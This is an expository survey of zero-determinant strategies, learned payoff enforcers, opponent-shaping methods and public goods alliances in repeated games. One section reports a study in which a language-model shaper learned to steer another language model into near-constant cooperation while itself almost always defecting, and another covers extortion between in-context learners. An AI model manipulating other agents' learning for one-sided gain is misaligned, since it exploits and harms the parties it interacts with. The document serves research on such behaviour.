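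Tit-for-tat in the ordinary game without discounting gives a simple check that the fall in ψ equals the imbalance. Let ψ be −5 when the enforcer cooperates and 0 when it defects. If the opponent exploits the enforcer, the imbalance is −5, and ψ rises by 5 when the enforcer switches from cooperation to defection. If the enforcer exploits the opponent, the imbalance is +5, and ψ falls by 5 when the enforcer returns to cooperation. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the imbalance is zero, and ψ stays the same because tit-for-tat repeats its move.

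*Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) extended zero-determinant strategies to repeated games with more than two actions, including a continuous range of contributions. The 2025 theorem generalises their condition to games with many states. It also covers an enforcer that sees only part of the state. In that case, ψ depends on what the enforcer observes, and the condition must hold on average for each true state and each opponent action.

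With this theorem, we can check a claim about the whole game by looking at pairs of neighbouring rounds. But we still have to find a strategy and a function ψ that together satisfy the condition.

### How the enforcer learns

McAvoy and colleagues use two neural networks, one for the strategy and one for ψ. Both start with random weights, and the enforcer improves them as follows:

1. It plays a game of random length against an opponent.
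2. For each pair of neighbouring rounds, it calculates the *violation*, the absolute difference between the two sides of the condition.
3. It adjusts the weights of both networks slightly, in the direction that reduces this violation.
4. It starts another game and keeps the networks it has trained so far.

In the tit-for-tat example, suppose the enforcer still cooperates 40% of the time after the opponent exploits it. The imbalance is −5, while the expected fall in ψ is −5 − (0.4 × −5) = −3, so the violation is 2. The enforcer can reduce the violation by cooperating less often after such rounds. It could also change ψ, but the same ψ has to work after all the other outcomes.

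In most of the experiments, the opponents don't learn. The enforcer plays each one in a single game, and each has a random memory-one strategy, drawn so that its probabilities are often near 0 or 1. These opponents provide varied experience. A zero-determinant strategy has to work against every opponent, so the enforcer doesn't need to practise against skilled ones, and scoring well against any opponent isn't its objective.

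The arrangement resembles *actor-critic* methods in reinforcement learning, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their expected payoff. McAvoy and colleagues caution that ψ does not estimate expected payoff. In simple repeated games, it roughly measures the enforcer's own contribution to the imbalance, but in games with several states it can be much harder to interpret.

The paper describes the enforcer as learning "through experience alone", but that experience has to include the opponent's payoffs, because the enforcer needs both players' payoffs to calculate the imbalance. In a game with known rules, it can work them out from the moves. In an unfamiliar environment, it would have to observe or estimate them, and if it got them wrong, it would enforce the wrong relation.

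The enforcer also has to see what the opponent did. Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions based only on the state of the environment. Past games have shaped such an agent's weights, but it can't respond to the opponent's last move, so it generally can't enforce a relation between payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues note that such an agent would have to retrain for every new opponent.

### Training against random opponents

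The simplest test was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The enforcer aimed for equal payoffs and played 100 random opponents one after another. With δ = 0.99, this gave it roughly 10,000 rounds of practice.

McAvoy and colleagues judged the result by the *payoff region*, the set of payoff pairs that remain possible once the enforcer has fixed its strategy. They proved that testing memory-one opponents is enough to map this region for opponents with any memory. Before training, the region was wide, and an opponent could raise its own payoff while lowering the enforcer's. After training, the enforcer played roughly tit-for-tat, and the region had shrunk almost to the line from mutual defection (1, 1) to mutual cooperation (3, 3).

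With discounting, the opening round affects the long-run payoffs, so the region can't shrink to exactly that line. But the unavoidable error is small. When δ = 0.99, tit-for-tat keeps the two payoffs within 0.05 points of each other.

Training also worked in the coin game, where the region again shrank almost to a line. Nakamura and Ueda later proved that tit-for-tat is a fair strategy in this game too. If red goes for a blue coin, a blue tit-for-tat player goes for the next red coin, so each gains and loses the same amount over the two rounds. Otherwise, blue leaves the red coin alone. The enforcer therefore had to discover a fairly simple rule, although nobody had told it to copy its opponent.

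### A target that no strategy can reach

The third test was a donation game with three actions. A player can defect, cooperate mildly (giving up 1 so the other player gets 3) or cooperate fully (giving up 2.5 so the other player gets 4). Full cooperation gives more but is less efficient. The enforcer's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Opponent cooperates mildly | Opponent cooperates fully | Opponent defects |
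|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer cooperates mildly** | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 | −1, 3 |
| **Enforcer cooperates fully** | 0.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | −2.5, 4 |
| **Enforcer defects** | 3, −1 | 4, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

When the enforcer aimed for equal payoffs, the payoff region again came close to a line, with mutual mild cooperation at the top. A selfish opponent would therefore learn to cooperate mildly, which gives the highest total payoff, even though the enforcer wasn't programmed to favor this outcome.

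McAvoy and colleagues then gave the enforcer a generous target with s = ½ and l = 2, so that the opponent's payoff would be half the enforcer's plus 1. No strategy can enforce this relation. An opponent that always cooperates fully shows the problem:

| Enforcer's action | Relation prescribes for opponent | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates mildly | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates fully | 1.75 | 1.5 |
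| Defects | 3 | −2.5 |

This opponent gets too little in every round, whatever the enforcer does, so the enforcer can't make up the shortfall later.

The enforcer trained on this target anyway. Its final strategy left a two-dimensional payoff region instead of a line, but the opponent's best response was still mild cooperation, which gave each player 2 points. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that an enforcer may not need to reduce the violation to zero to create the right incentive. This is encouraging for complicated games, where exact strategies may not exist, but the result covers only one game and one target. The theorem does not guarantee that the best point in an approximate region will be the efficient one.

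The theorem's proof does limit how far the payoffs can stray. If the violation is never more than 0.1 after any combination of state and actions, the long-run imbalance can't exceed 0.1 either, because it is an average of the individual violations. But this requires the violation to stay within 0.1 for every combination, including those that rarely came up in training. Unlike a random opponent, one that is trying to raise its payoff might seek out a combination with a larger violation and return to it repeatedly.

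### The learner's path

McAvoy and colleagues illustrate how enforcing a linear relation between the players' payoffs protects the enforcer while the opponent is still learning. They compare three kinds of fixed strategy against a selfish learner in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −2.

Against a typical memory-one strategy, the learner ended up always defecting and got a high payoff, while the other player got a low one. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it eventually learned to cooperate fully, but this could take a long time, during which the enforcer's payoff could fall. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate quickly, and both payoffs rose throughout.

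The size of the reward for cooperating probably explains much of the difference in speed. With these payoffs, an opponent that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5, and gains only 0.5 by cooperating fully. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent defector gets 0 in the long run and gains 3 by cooperating. Until the learner improves, the win-stay, lose-shift enforcer alternates between −2 and 0, losing an average of one point per round.

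### Rewards that come rarely

In the last test, the enforcer faced a learner from the start. Each ordinary round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by a run of "null" rounds, in which both players still chose actions but neither gained or lost anything. A memory-one enforcer seems to be at a disadvantage here, because by the next ordinary round its memory no longer includes what the opponent did in the previous one.

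The enforcer can get around this by using its own moves as a memory. If it copies the opponent's last real move in the first null round, then repeats its own move in each later null round and in the next real one, it still responds to the last real round, even though it never remembers more than one round. In the theorem, ψ carries the uncorrected imbalance through the null rounds. McAvoy and colleagues add that this works even if the enforcer can't see the opponent's moves in the null rounds. With four actions available in those rounds, it could record which of the four outcomes had occurred in the last real round.

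The opponent was a policy-gradient learner. Averaged over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose slowly. Some runs reached full cooperation quickly, while in others the payoffs stayed low.

To find out which player was responsible for the stalling, McAvoy and colleagues drew the payoff region after 100 games for a run that succeeded and for one that stalled. The enforcer had aligned the incentives in both runs. The learner in the stalled run could therefore have raised both payoffs by cooperating more, but it had not learned to do so. They suggest that a more sophisticated learner would do better.

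Chen and Zinger's theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it assumes that the learner can tell which small changes will help. Telling this was especially hard here because any reward for cooperating arrived only after the null rounds. The enforcer was also still learning, so the incentives were changing during the early games.

The stalled run also shows that payoffs alone are a poor test of an enforcer, because someone who saw only the low scores would probably conclude that the enforcer had failed.

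### Larger and less regular games

McAvoy and colleagues study only two-player games with interchangeable roles, so neither player has a built-in advantage over the whole game. The theorem doesn't require this symmetry, but without it equal payoffs are a questionable measure of fairness. In the coin game, the players swap positions every round and a random draw sets the first colour. If one player had better opportunities throughout, an enforcer of equal payoffs might take away most of that player's advantage.

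The test games are also small, and the number of possible strategies grows quickly as states are added. A one-state game has 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise, but a two-state game can have 65,536 and a three-state game about 69 billion. In a larger game, a designer could test an enforcer only against a sample of opponents. Choosing a target is also harder. Folk theorems describe which payoffs an equilibrium can support in a repeated game, but for stochastic games in general, it is undecidable even whether an equilibrium exists in which a given player wins.

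Although the theorem allows for partial observation, the enforcers in the tests could see the state. In the games with several states, the state changed on a fixed schedule that the players couldn't influence. The tests therefore leave out how, in the shared lake, taking too much today leaves less for everyone tomorrow.

Random changes of state, which McAvoy and colleagues list among the remaining challenges, also create a problem for the algorithm. The theorem requires the condition to hold on average over the possible next states, but the enforcer measures the violation using only the state that follows. If ψ differs between the possible next states, even a strategy that satisfies the condition will appear to violate it in individual rounds, and training may push the enforcer away from that strategy.

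Nakamura and Ueda show that a fair strategy always exists in games where defection leads to a worse state, as long as the two players' positions are symmetric in every state. This holds whatever rule governs the changes of state. The enforcer can use the correction rule for repeated games, calculating each imbalance from the payoffs of the state in which it arose.

This strategy need not be tit-for-tat. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the good state and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the bad state, and the game is in the good state only after mutual cooperation. An opponent can defect against a tit-for-tat player in the good state and gain 5 points on it. The game then moves to the bad state, where the opponent cooperates while the tit-for-tat player retaliates, so the opponent loses only 3 of those points. One round of mutual cooperation takes them back to the good state. By repeating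 this, the opponent gains 2 points on the tit-for-tat player every three rounds, although both would earn more by always cooperating. An enforcer that corrects in proportion to the imbalance, with φ = 1/5, goes back to cooperating with probability only 3/5 after each retaliation in the bad state, so on average it recovers the full 5 points.

Games in which the players' positions are not symmetric in each state are harder. One example is an otherwise standard prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays the enforcer 4 and the opponent −2 in odd rounds, and the reverse in even rounds. The players are still in equal positions overall, and mutual defection still pays 1 each on average. But by Nakamura and Ueda's condition, no memory-one zero-determinant strategy can equalise the payoffs. An enforcer trained on this game with McAvoy and colleagues' algorithm could not reduce the violation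 to zero.

A longer memory solves the problem in this case. *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (Ueda, 2026) studies enforcers that keep a running total of the imbalance and choose whichever action is safest for reducing it. In the example, the enforcer cooperates whenever it is ahead. When it is level or behind, it defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. It then gains at least 5 points on the opponent in each odd round and loses at most 5 in each even round, so it can't keep falling further behind. An opponent that always cooperates still gets 3 points per round in the long run, so the incentive to cooperate remains.

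Ueda proves exactly when such a strategy works in games whose state changes predictably. Over any repeating sequence of states, the enforcer must not fall further behind while trying to catch up, or get further ahead while trying to give points back. The number of sequences to check can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ueda leaves games with random changes of state as an open problem.

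## Shaping other learning agents and language models

A zero-determinant strategy fixes which payoffs the opponent can get but does not control how the opponent learns. *Opponent shaping* aims to influence that learning by training one agent, the *shaper*, to take into account how its behaviour changes what the opponent learns. The shaper can therefore alter its play as the opponent changes, for example by rewarding cooperation at first and exploiting it later. This gives it more options than an agent playing a zero-determinant strategy, but no theorem guarantees that it will succeed against every opponent.

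Most of the experiments use a *naive learner* as the opponent, which is an agent that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting in every round.

### From reciprocity to extortion

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. A naive learner improves its payoff against the opponent's current strategy, while a LOLA agent improves it against the strategy that the opponent will have after its next learning step:

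maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two strategies, V₁ and V₂ are the players' long-run payoffs, and η is the opponent's step size. The opponent's step depends on θ₁, so the agent can gain by changing what the opponent learns. For example, if the agent returns cooperation more often, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperating.

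When two LOLA agents learned together, their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for two naive learners. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the result surprised the researchers, who hadn't built reciprocity into the method.

LOLA looks only one step ahead and, in its basic form, needs access to the opponent's parameters. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can lead to large losses. In the game of chicken, where a player gains 1 by driving straight at an opponent that swerves but both lose 100 if neither swerves, two LOLA agents averaged −86.

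That figure comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called M-FOS to avoid these problems. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. Each step is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma, after which the opponent updates its strategy and M-FOS chooses its next one. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 such steps, without needing to know the opponent's learning rule.

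The next table gives Lu and colleagues' results. In their version of the game, with 3 added to every payoff, a player gets 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 1.70 | 1.48 |
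| LOLA | LOLA | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

LOLA took the larger share from a naive learner, but the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. It did worse against M-FOS, which played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating fairly reliably, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. The learner changed its strategy too slowly to keep up with these switches.

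M-FOS is widely credited with rediscovering zero-determinant extortion. The evidence comes from its games against an opponent that had access to M-FOS's next strategy and could calculate a best response before playing, although the paper's introduction places the discovery in games against naive learners. The possible payoffs lay almost on a line that favoured M-FOS, which averaged 2.29, compared with an extortioner's maximum of 2.5 in this game. Extortion makes sense here because an opponent that responds instantly leaves M-FOS no delay to exploit. M-FOS can only choose a strategy to which the best response gives M-FOS a high payoff, which is the problem that Press and Dyson's extortioner solves.

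*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) similarly found that zero-determinant extortion closely approximated the strategies its shapers learned against naive learners, but not randomly chosen strategies. It also explains why these shapers don't simply defect. A naive learner moves towards cooperation only if cooperating sometimes increases its reward, so a shaper that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating in return.

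### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Its method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS and on *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which simplified M-FOS. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scored 4 for exploiting the other, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

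In each round, a model received a description of the game and the outcome of the previous round, then output a single letter, C or D. The opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total payoff over all of them. Its prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes, which carried over between episodes. The shaper therefore had information about the effects of the opponent's learning, without access to the opponent's weights.

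After training, each pair played 100 games with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

A payoff of 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma means that the opponent cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper almost always defected.

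No zero-determinant strategy with a positive slope could do this. An opponent that always defects averages at least 1, and constant defection gives it its lowest payoff on an upward-sloping line, so the opponent can never average less than 1. The extortioner's payoff is capped at just under 3.67, when the opponent cooperates fully and gets barely more than 1.

The shaper's opponent was equally free to defect and would have earned about ten times as much by doing so, but it had learned a bad strategy. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. By then the opponent rarely defected, so its training data probably contained little evidence that defecting would earn more. The experiments stopped after 200 to 300 rounds of training, and the opponent might have recovered with more training.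 A learner could protect itself by checking whether its average payoff had fallen below the 1 point it can always secure.

Several controls support the conclusion that training across the opponent's updates caused the exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode made no difference, and both still ended up with 1. In chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 against its opponent's 1.38. But when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters the opponent used for its moves, which changed how it initially played, the better-informed learner got 1 and the opponent got 3. A shaper facing that opponent got nearly 3.

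The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning at least 3.95 against each. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, while keeping the naive learner's settings mostly fixed. The results therefore show that a shaper can be trained for each of these opponents, but they don't show that a single shaper can handle them all.

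The same method can benefit both players if the shaper has an incentive to make that happen. In the stag hunt, two players each get a payoff of 4 by hunting a stag together, but a player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, and their average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its opponent 2.86, compared with 1 each for two naive learners. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which moved the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting. Under that reward, the shaper does better by cooperating even with a defector, since the total is then 4 instead of 2. Rewarding an agent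 for the total is therefore not enough to make it steer well, because its strategy must also include withholding cooperation, as a fair enforcer's does by design.

We can't infer much about today's leading language models from these results. The models in the experiment were small, answered without reasoning first and couldn't communicate with each other. A more capable model might be a better shaper, but it might also notice that it could earn more by defecting. The opponent also had to keep training on data from its games with the shaper, which many deployed models don't do.

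### When both agents shape each other

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it has seen earlier in an interaction, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this ability can be enough to make an agent vulnerable to extortion. They used small sequence models, which choose each move from the full history of the game.

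In one experiment, an agent trained against random memory-one strategies without being told which one it faced. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the 100-round game and play a best response. Its weights were then frozen, and a second agent trained against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which adapted by cooperating on unfair terms.

Finally, they trained two of these extortionate agents against each other, and both became more cooperative. Two fixed extortioners end up in mutual defection, but these agents could still adapt within a game, so each partly gave in to the other's pressure. Updates to their weights then reinforced the cooperation.

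Agents trained from the start on an even mixture of random strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. They defected if they trained only against another learner, or if they knew from the start whom they were playing. In both cases they didn't need to work out their opponent's strategy from its moves, so they didn't develop the adaptability that made the cooperating agents open to influence. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already learn in context. But the cooperation depended on the designers choosing a suitable training mixture for both agents, and a single enforcer cannot choose how its opponent is trained.

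### A learned strategy among zero-determinant players

Reinforcement learning can also produce a fixed strategy that copes with many kinds of opponent. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained agents with two rounds of memory to earn a high payoff and outscore their opponents. The resulting strategy, called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, copies the opponent's last move, except that it forgives a defection in the first round and cooperates after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection.

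Su and colleagues tested the learned strategy in 20-round games with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding eight zero-determinant strategies to a group of seven well-known strategies lowered the group's average payoff from 2.15 to 1.93. When the learned strategy joined, it raised the average again and scored higher than nearly all the others.

The learned strategy still scores lower than an extortioner. In a long game against the extortionate enforcer from earlier sections, with a factor of 3, it gets 1.51 per round and the extortioner gets 2.52. Tit-for-tat would hold both players to 1. The learned strategy's repeated offers of cooperation raise its own payoff above that level, but they raise the extortioner's by three times as much. With the generous enforcer, it settles into full cooperation and both get 3.

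### Advantage Alignment

LOLA has to calculate how the opponent's learning would respond to each change in its own strategy, which is expensive for large neural networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to one extra term in an ordinary learning rule. The *advantage* of a round's moves is the payoff a player can expect after them minus the payoff it could expect before them. An ordinary learner makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment uses an adjusted figure:

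adjusted advantage = own advantage now + βδ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (opponent's advantage now)

The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and δ is the discount factor. The term favours moves that help the opponent if the game has been going well for the agent, and moves that hurt the opponent if it has been going badly.

Suppose βδ is ½ and cooperating now would leave the agent 0.5 worse off and the opponent 2 better off. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + ½ × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so the agent learns to cooperate more in that situation. If they add up to −1, the adjusted advantage is −1.5, so the agent learns to cooperate less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way played roughly tit-for-tat.

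This resembles the zero-determinant correction rule, but Advantage Alignment only influences training and doesn't enforce any relation between the payoffs. It also requires an estimate of the opponent's payoffs. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, which keeps good equilibria stable but also prevents the term from leading two agents that already always defect to cooperate.

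In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why agents usually avoid that trap. Early in training, an agent's payoff estimates lag behind its improving play, so its rounds tend to go better than expected. Its past advantages are then positive on average, and the extra term makes it favour moves that help others. The effect fades as the estimates catch up.

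They applied the method to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them, and investors decide which companies to fund. With more than two agents, the formula replaces the single opponent's advantage with the sum of all the other agents' advantages.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners and the same climate risk, despite spending less on reducing it. Ordinary learners that were each trained to maximise everyone's combined payoff failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suggest that it then became too hard for each agent to tell how its own actions had affected the total.

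The simulation became a social dilemma only after the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective as in the original model. Even then, ordinary learners spent too much on it, whereas selfish agents in a social dilemma normally spend too little. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better timing and coordination.

The study also doesn't show one agent steering the others, because every company and investor used Advantage Alignment, with one network shared by the companies and another by the investors. The group formula would also make such steering difficult, because it multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same record of the learning agent's own past results. An agent that has done badly therefore learns to withhold help from all the others, including those that cooperated.

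## What one player can control in a larger group

In a group, a player using a zero-determinant strategy makes one move per round, and that move affects everyone else alike, so the player can't reward one of the others while punishing another.

Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, and Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, independently found that one player can fix a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and the average long-run payoff of the others. The relation holds whatever the others do, even if they coordinate against that player. But it only constrains their average, so it doesn't show that one player can steer each of the others' payoffs.

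### The public goods game

The *public goods game* extends the prisoner's dilemma to n players. In each round, every player either contributes an amount c to a common pool or keeps it. The pool then grows by a factor r, between 1 and n, and all n players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. A contribution of c therefore returns rc/n to the contributor, which is less than c, and rc to the whole group, which is more than c.

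The main example here has five players, contributions of 1 and r = 3, so each contribution pays 0.6 to everyone.

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for contributing** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Payoff for not contributing** | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A player always gets 0.4 more by keeping its money, but everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does.

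Hilbe and colleagues' recipe uses the same correction rule as in the two-player game, with the others' average in place of the opponent's payoff. In the public goods game, the enforcer contributes in the next round with these probabilities:

- after contributing: 1 − φ[(1 − s)(own payoff − l) + c × (share of the others who didn't contribute)]
- after not contributing: φ[(1 − s)(l − own payoff) + c × (share of the others who did contribute)]

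The enforcer only needs to know how many of the others contributed, not which ones. The earlier proof still applies because it uses only the enforcer's own probability of cooperating. Pan and colleagues used Press and Dyson's method instead. With five players, a round has 32 possible outcomes, so the matrix has 32 rows, but one of its columns still depends only on the enforcer's strategy.

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* gives a quick test for recognising these strategies in the public goods game. Each additional contributor among the other players must change the player's probability of contributing by the same amount. The effect of the player's own last move on that probability must also be the same however many others contributed.

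### Proportional tit-for-tat

Setting s = 1 and φ = 1/c gives *proportional tit-for-tat*, in which a player contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the other players who contributed in the last round. If three of the four other players contributed, the probability is ¾. With two players, this is ordinary tit-for-tat.

Proportional tit-for-tat makes the enforcer's payoff equal to the others' average. Everyone gets the same amount from the pool, so payoffs differ only in how much each player puts in. The enforcer contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the previous round, so in the long run it contributes exactly as often as they do on average.

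Earlier researchers had mostly generalised tit-for-tat differently, using threshold rules, under which a player contributes if at least some fixed number of others did. Hilbe and colleagues point out that these rules neither produce fair outcomes nor enforce a linear relation.

Proportional tit-for-tat is fair only in that the enforcer doesn't take advantage of the group. It doesn't equalise payoffs among the other players, and a player who never contributes still does better than one who always does.

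### The limits for a single player

Fair strategies exist for every group size and every social dilemma that Hilbe and colleagues consider, as long as future payoffs are not discounted. Other kinds of payoff relation become harder to enforce as the group grows.

An equalizer has to offset everything the others do to their own average payoff. In the five-player example, the enforcer can change that average by only 0.6, by contributing or not. If the enforcer doesn't contribute, the others can move it from 0, when none of them contributes, to 1.4, when they all do. The enforcer can't offset a change that large, so no equalizer exists in this example. In general, a single player can fix the others' average only if n is at most 2r/(r − 1). With r = 1.5, this allows groups of up to six. With r = 3, the limit is three players, but n must be larger than r, so no group size allows an equalizer.

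A single player can't be arbitrarily extortionate either. Once r exceeds n/(n − 1), the extortion factor can be at most

(n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n)

For r = 3, the largest payoff ratio an extortioner can demand is 1.71 in a group of five and 1.54 in a group of 20, and it approaches 1.5 as the group grows. A free rider gets this maximum ratio when everyone else cooperates. In a group of five, the free rider gets 2.4 and the others get 1.4 each. An extortioner can't demand more because it can't lead the others by more than one contribution in any round. Generous strategies have the same lower limit on their slope as extortionate ones, which is 0.58 in the five-player example.

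*Evolutionary performance* lists never contributing as a zero-determinant strategy, with a baseline of 0 and this same slope. In a larger group, unlike between two players, the slope can be upward even for a player that ignores what everyone else does, because when one of the others contributes, the rest benefit along with the free rider. So an upward slope doesn't show that the enforcer is giving anyone a reason to cooperate.

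Pan and colleagues welcome these limits because a larger group or multiplier restrains a selfish player, but the same limits apply to an enforcer with good intentions.

### Alliances

Several players can enforce more than one can. Hilbe and colleagues define an alliance as k players who use the same zero-determinant strategy, and call the remaining n − k players outsiders. Each ally enforces its own relation with everyone else's average. Adding up these relations gives one between the allies' average payoff and the outsiders', with the same baseline and a new slope:

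alliance's slope = (s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k)

In a group of five, one player using an extortionate strategy with s = 0.8 holds the others' average payoff to 80% of its own. If two players use this strategy as allies, the outsiders average 73% of what each ally gets. With three allies the figure is 60%, and with four it is 20%. Each ally's strategy stays the same, but the 80% applies to the average of all the other players, including its allies, so as the alliance grows, the shortfall is spread over fewer outsiders.

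| What allies can do when r = 3 | Allies needed in a group of 5 | Allies needed in a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the outsiders' average at some value | 3 | 10 |
| Fix it at any value from 0 to 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Extort without limit | 4 | 14 |

An alliance can extort without limit if its share of the group, k/n, is at least (r − 1)/r, which is two thirds when r = 3. At exactly that share, if every outsider contributes and no ally does, the outsiders only get their own money back while the allies profit from the pool. The outsiders' gain can therefore be arbitrarily small compared with the allies'.

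Pan and colleagues appear to contradict Hilbe and colleagues by concluding that several zero-determinant players can't collude to control the others and that "each fights his own battle". Pan and colleagues looked for a joint strategy in the matrix columns that two players control together, and report that such strategies generally don't exist. Hilbe and colleagues' alliances don't need a joint strategy of this kind, because the relations their members enforce separately already add up to stronger control.

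Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven, with r = 3 and outsiders who used random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the largest lead over the outsiders, but generous ones earned the most once they were large enough. When an outsider defects, fair and extortionate allies retaliate, which lowers the other allies' payoffs too.

Alliances are much less powerful in the *volunteer's dilemma*, where one volunteer is enough to produce a benefit b for everyone, and each volunteer pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. Proportional tit-for-tat is still fair, but even an alliance of everyone except one player can't extort by a factor above b/(b − c), which is 3 when b = 1.5 and c = 1. This is because an outsider can always volunteer and get b − c. For the same reason, allies can fix an outsider's payoff only if there is a single outsider, and only at b −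 c.

Steering should also have a different aim in the volunteer's dilemma. The group does best with exactly one volunteer per round, because any additional volunteering is wasted. A generous strategy uses the payoff when everyone volunteers as its baseline, so it steers the group towards the wrong outcome.

### The average and the individual

Hilbe and colleagues call full cooperation the outsiders' "collective best reply" to an extortionate alliance. If the outsiders chose their strategies together to maximise their average payoff, an upward-sloping relation would steer them as it steers a single opponent. But each outsider usually cares about its own payoff rather than the average.

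In the five-player example, one player uses proportional tit-for-tat, three always contribute, and the fifth chooses whether to contribute. If the fifth player contributes, everyone gets 2. If it never contributes, three of the tit-for-tat player's four co-players still do, so the tit-for-tat player contributes in ¾ of rounds.

| Player | Payoff if the fifth player contributes | Payoff if it doesn't |
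|---|---|---|
| Fifth player | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Each unconditional contributor | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Enforcer | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Average of the four others | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The enforcer's payoff equals the others' average in both cases, as the theorem implies. But the fifth player gains 0.25 by defecting, while the group loses 2.5. The enforcer responds to the defection by contributing only a quarter less often. This costs the defector 0.15, less than the 0.4 it saves by keeping its money.

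No other zero-determinant strategy solves this problem. To sustain full cooperation, the enforcer must always contribute after everyone has contributed, and only fair and generous strategies do that. Fair strategies all lead to the same payoffs here, and generous ones are more lenient to the defector.

We can work out how many enforcers it would take. Suppose k players use proportional tit-for-tat and the other n − k players, the outsiders, contribute at fixed rates. In the long run, each enforcer contributes as often as the outsiders do on average, so the whole group contributes at that rate. If one outsider switches from never contributing to always contributing, the outsiders' average rate rises by 1/(n − k). That player's share of the pool then rises by rc/(n − k), while its contribution rises by c.

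The k enforcers therefore have the same effect on an outsider's incentives as shrinking the group from n players to n − k. A player who defects while all the other outsiders contribute gets

rc(n − 1 − k) / (n − k)

A lone defector earns no more than the cooperative payoff, rc − c, when the number of enforcers, k, is at least n − r, where n is the group size. With r = 3, that means two enforcers in a group of five, but 17 in a group of 20. If c = 1, even ten enforcers in the group of 20 would leave a lone defector with 2.7, compared with 2 for cooperating.

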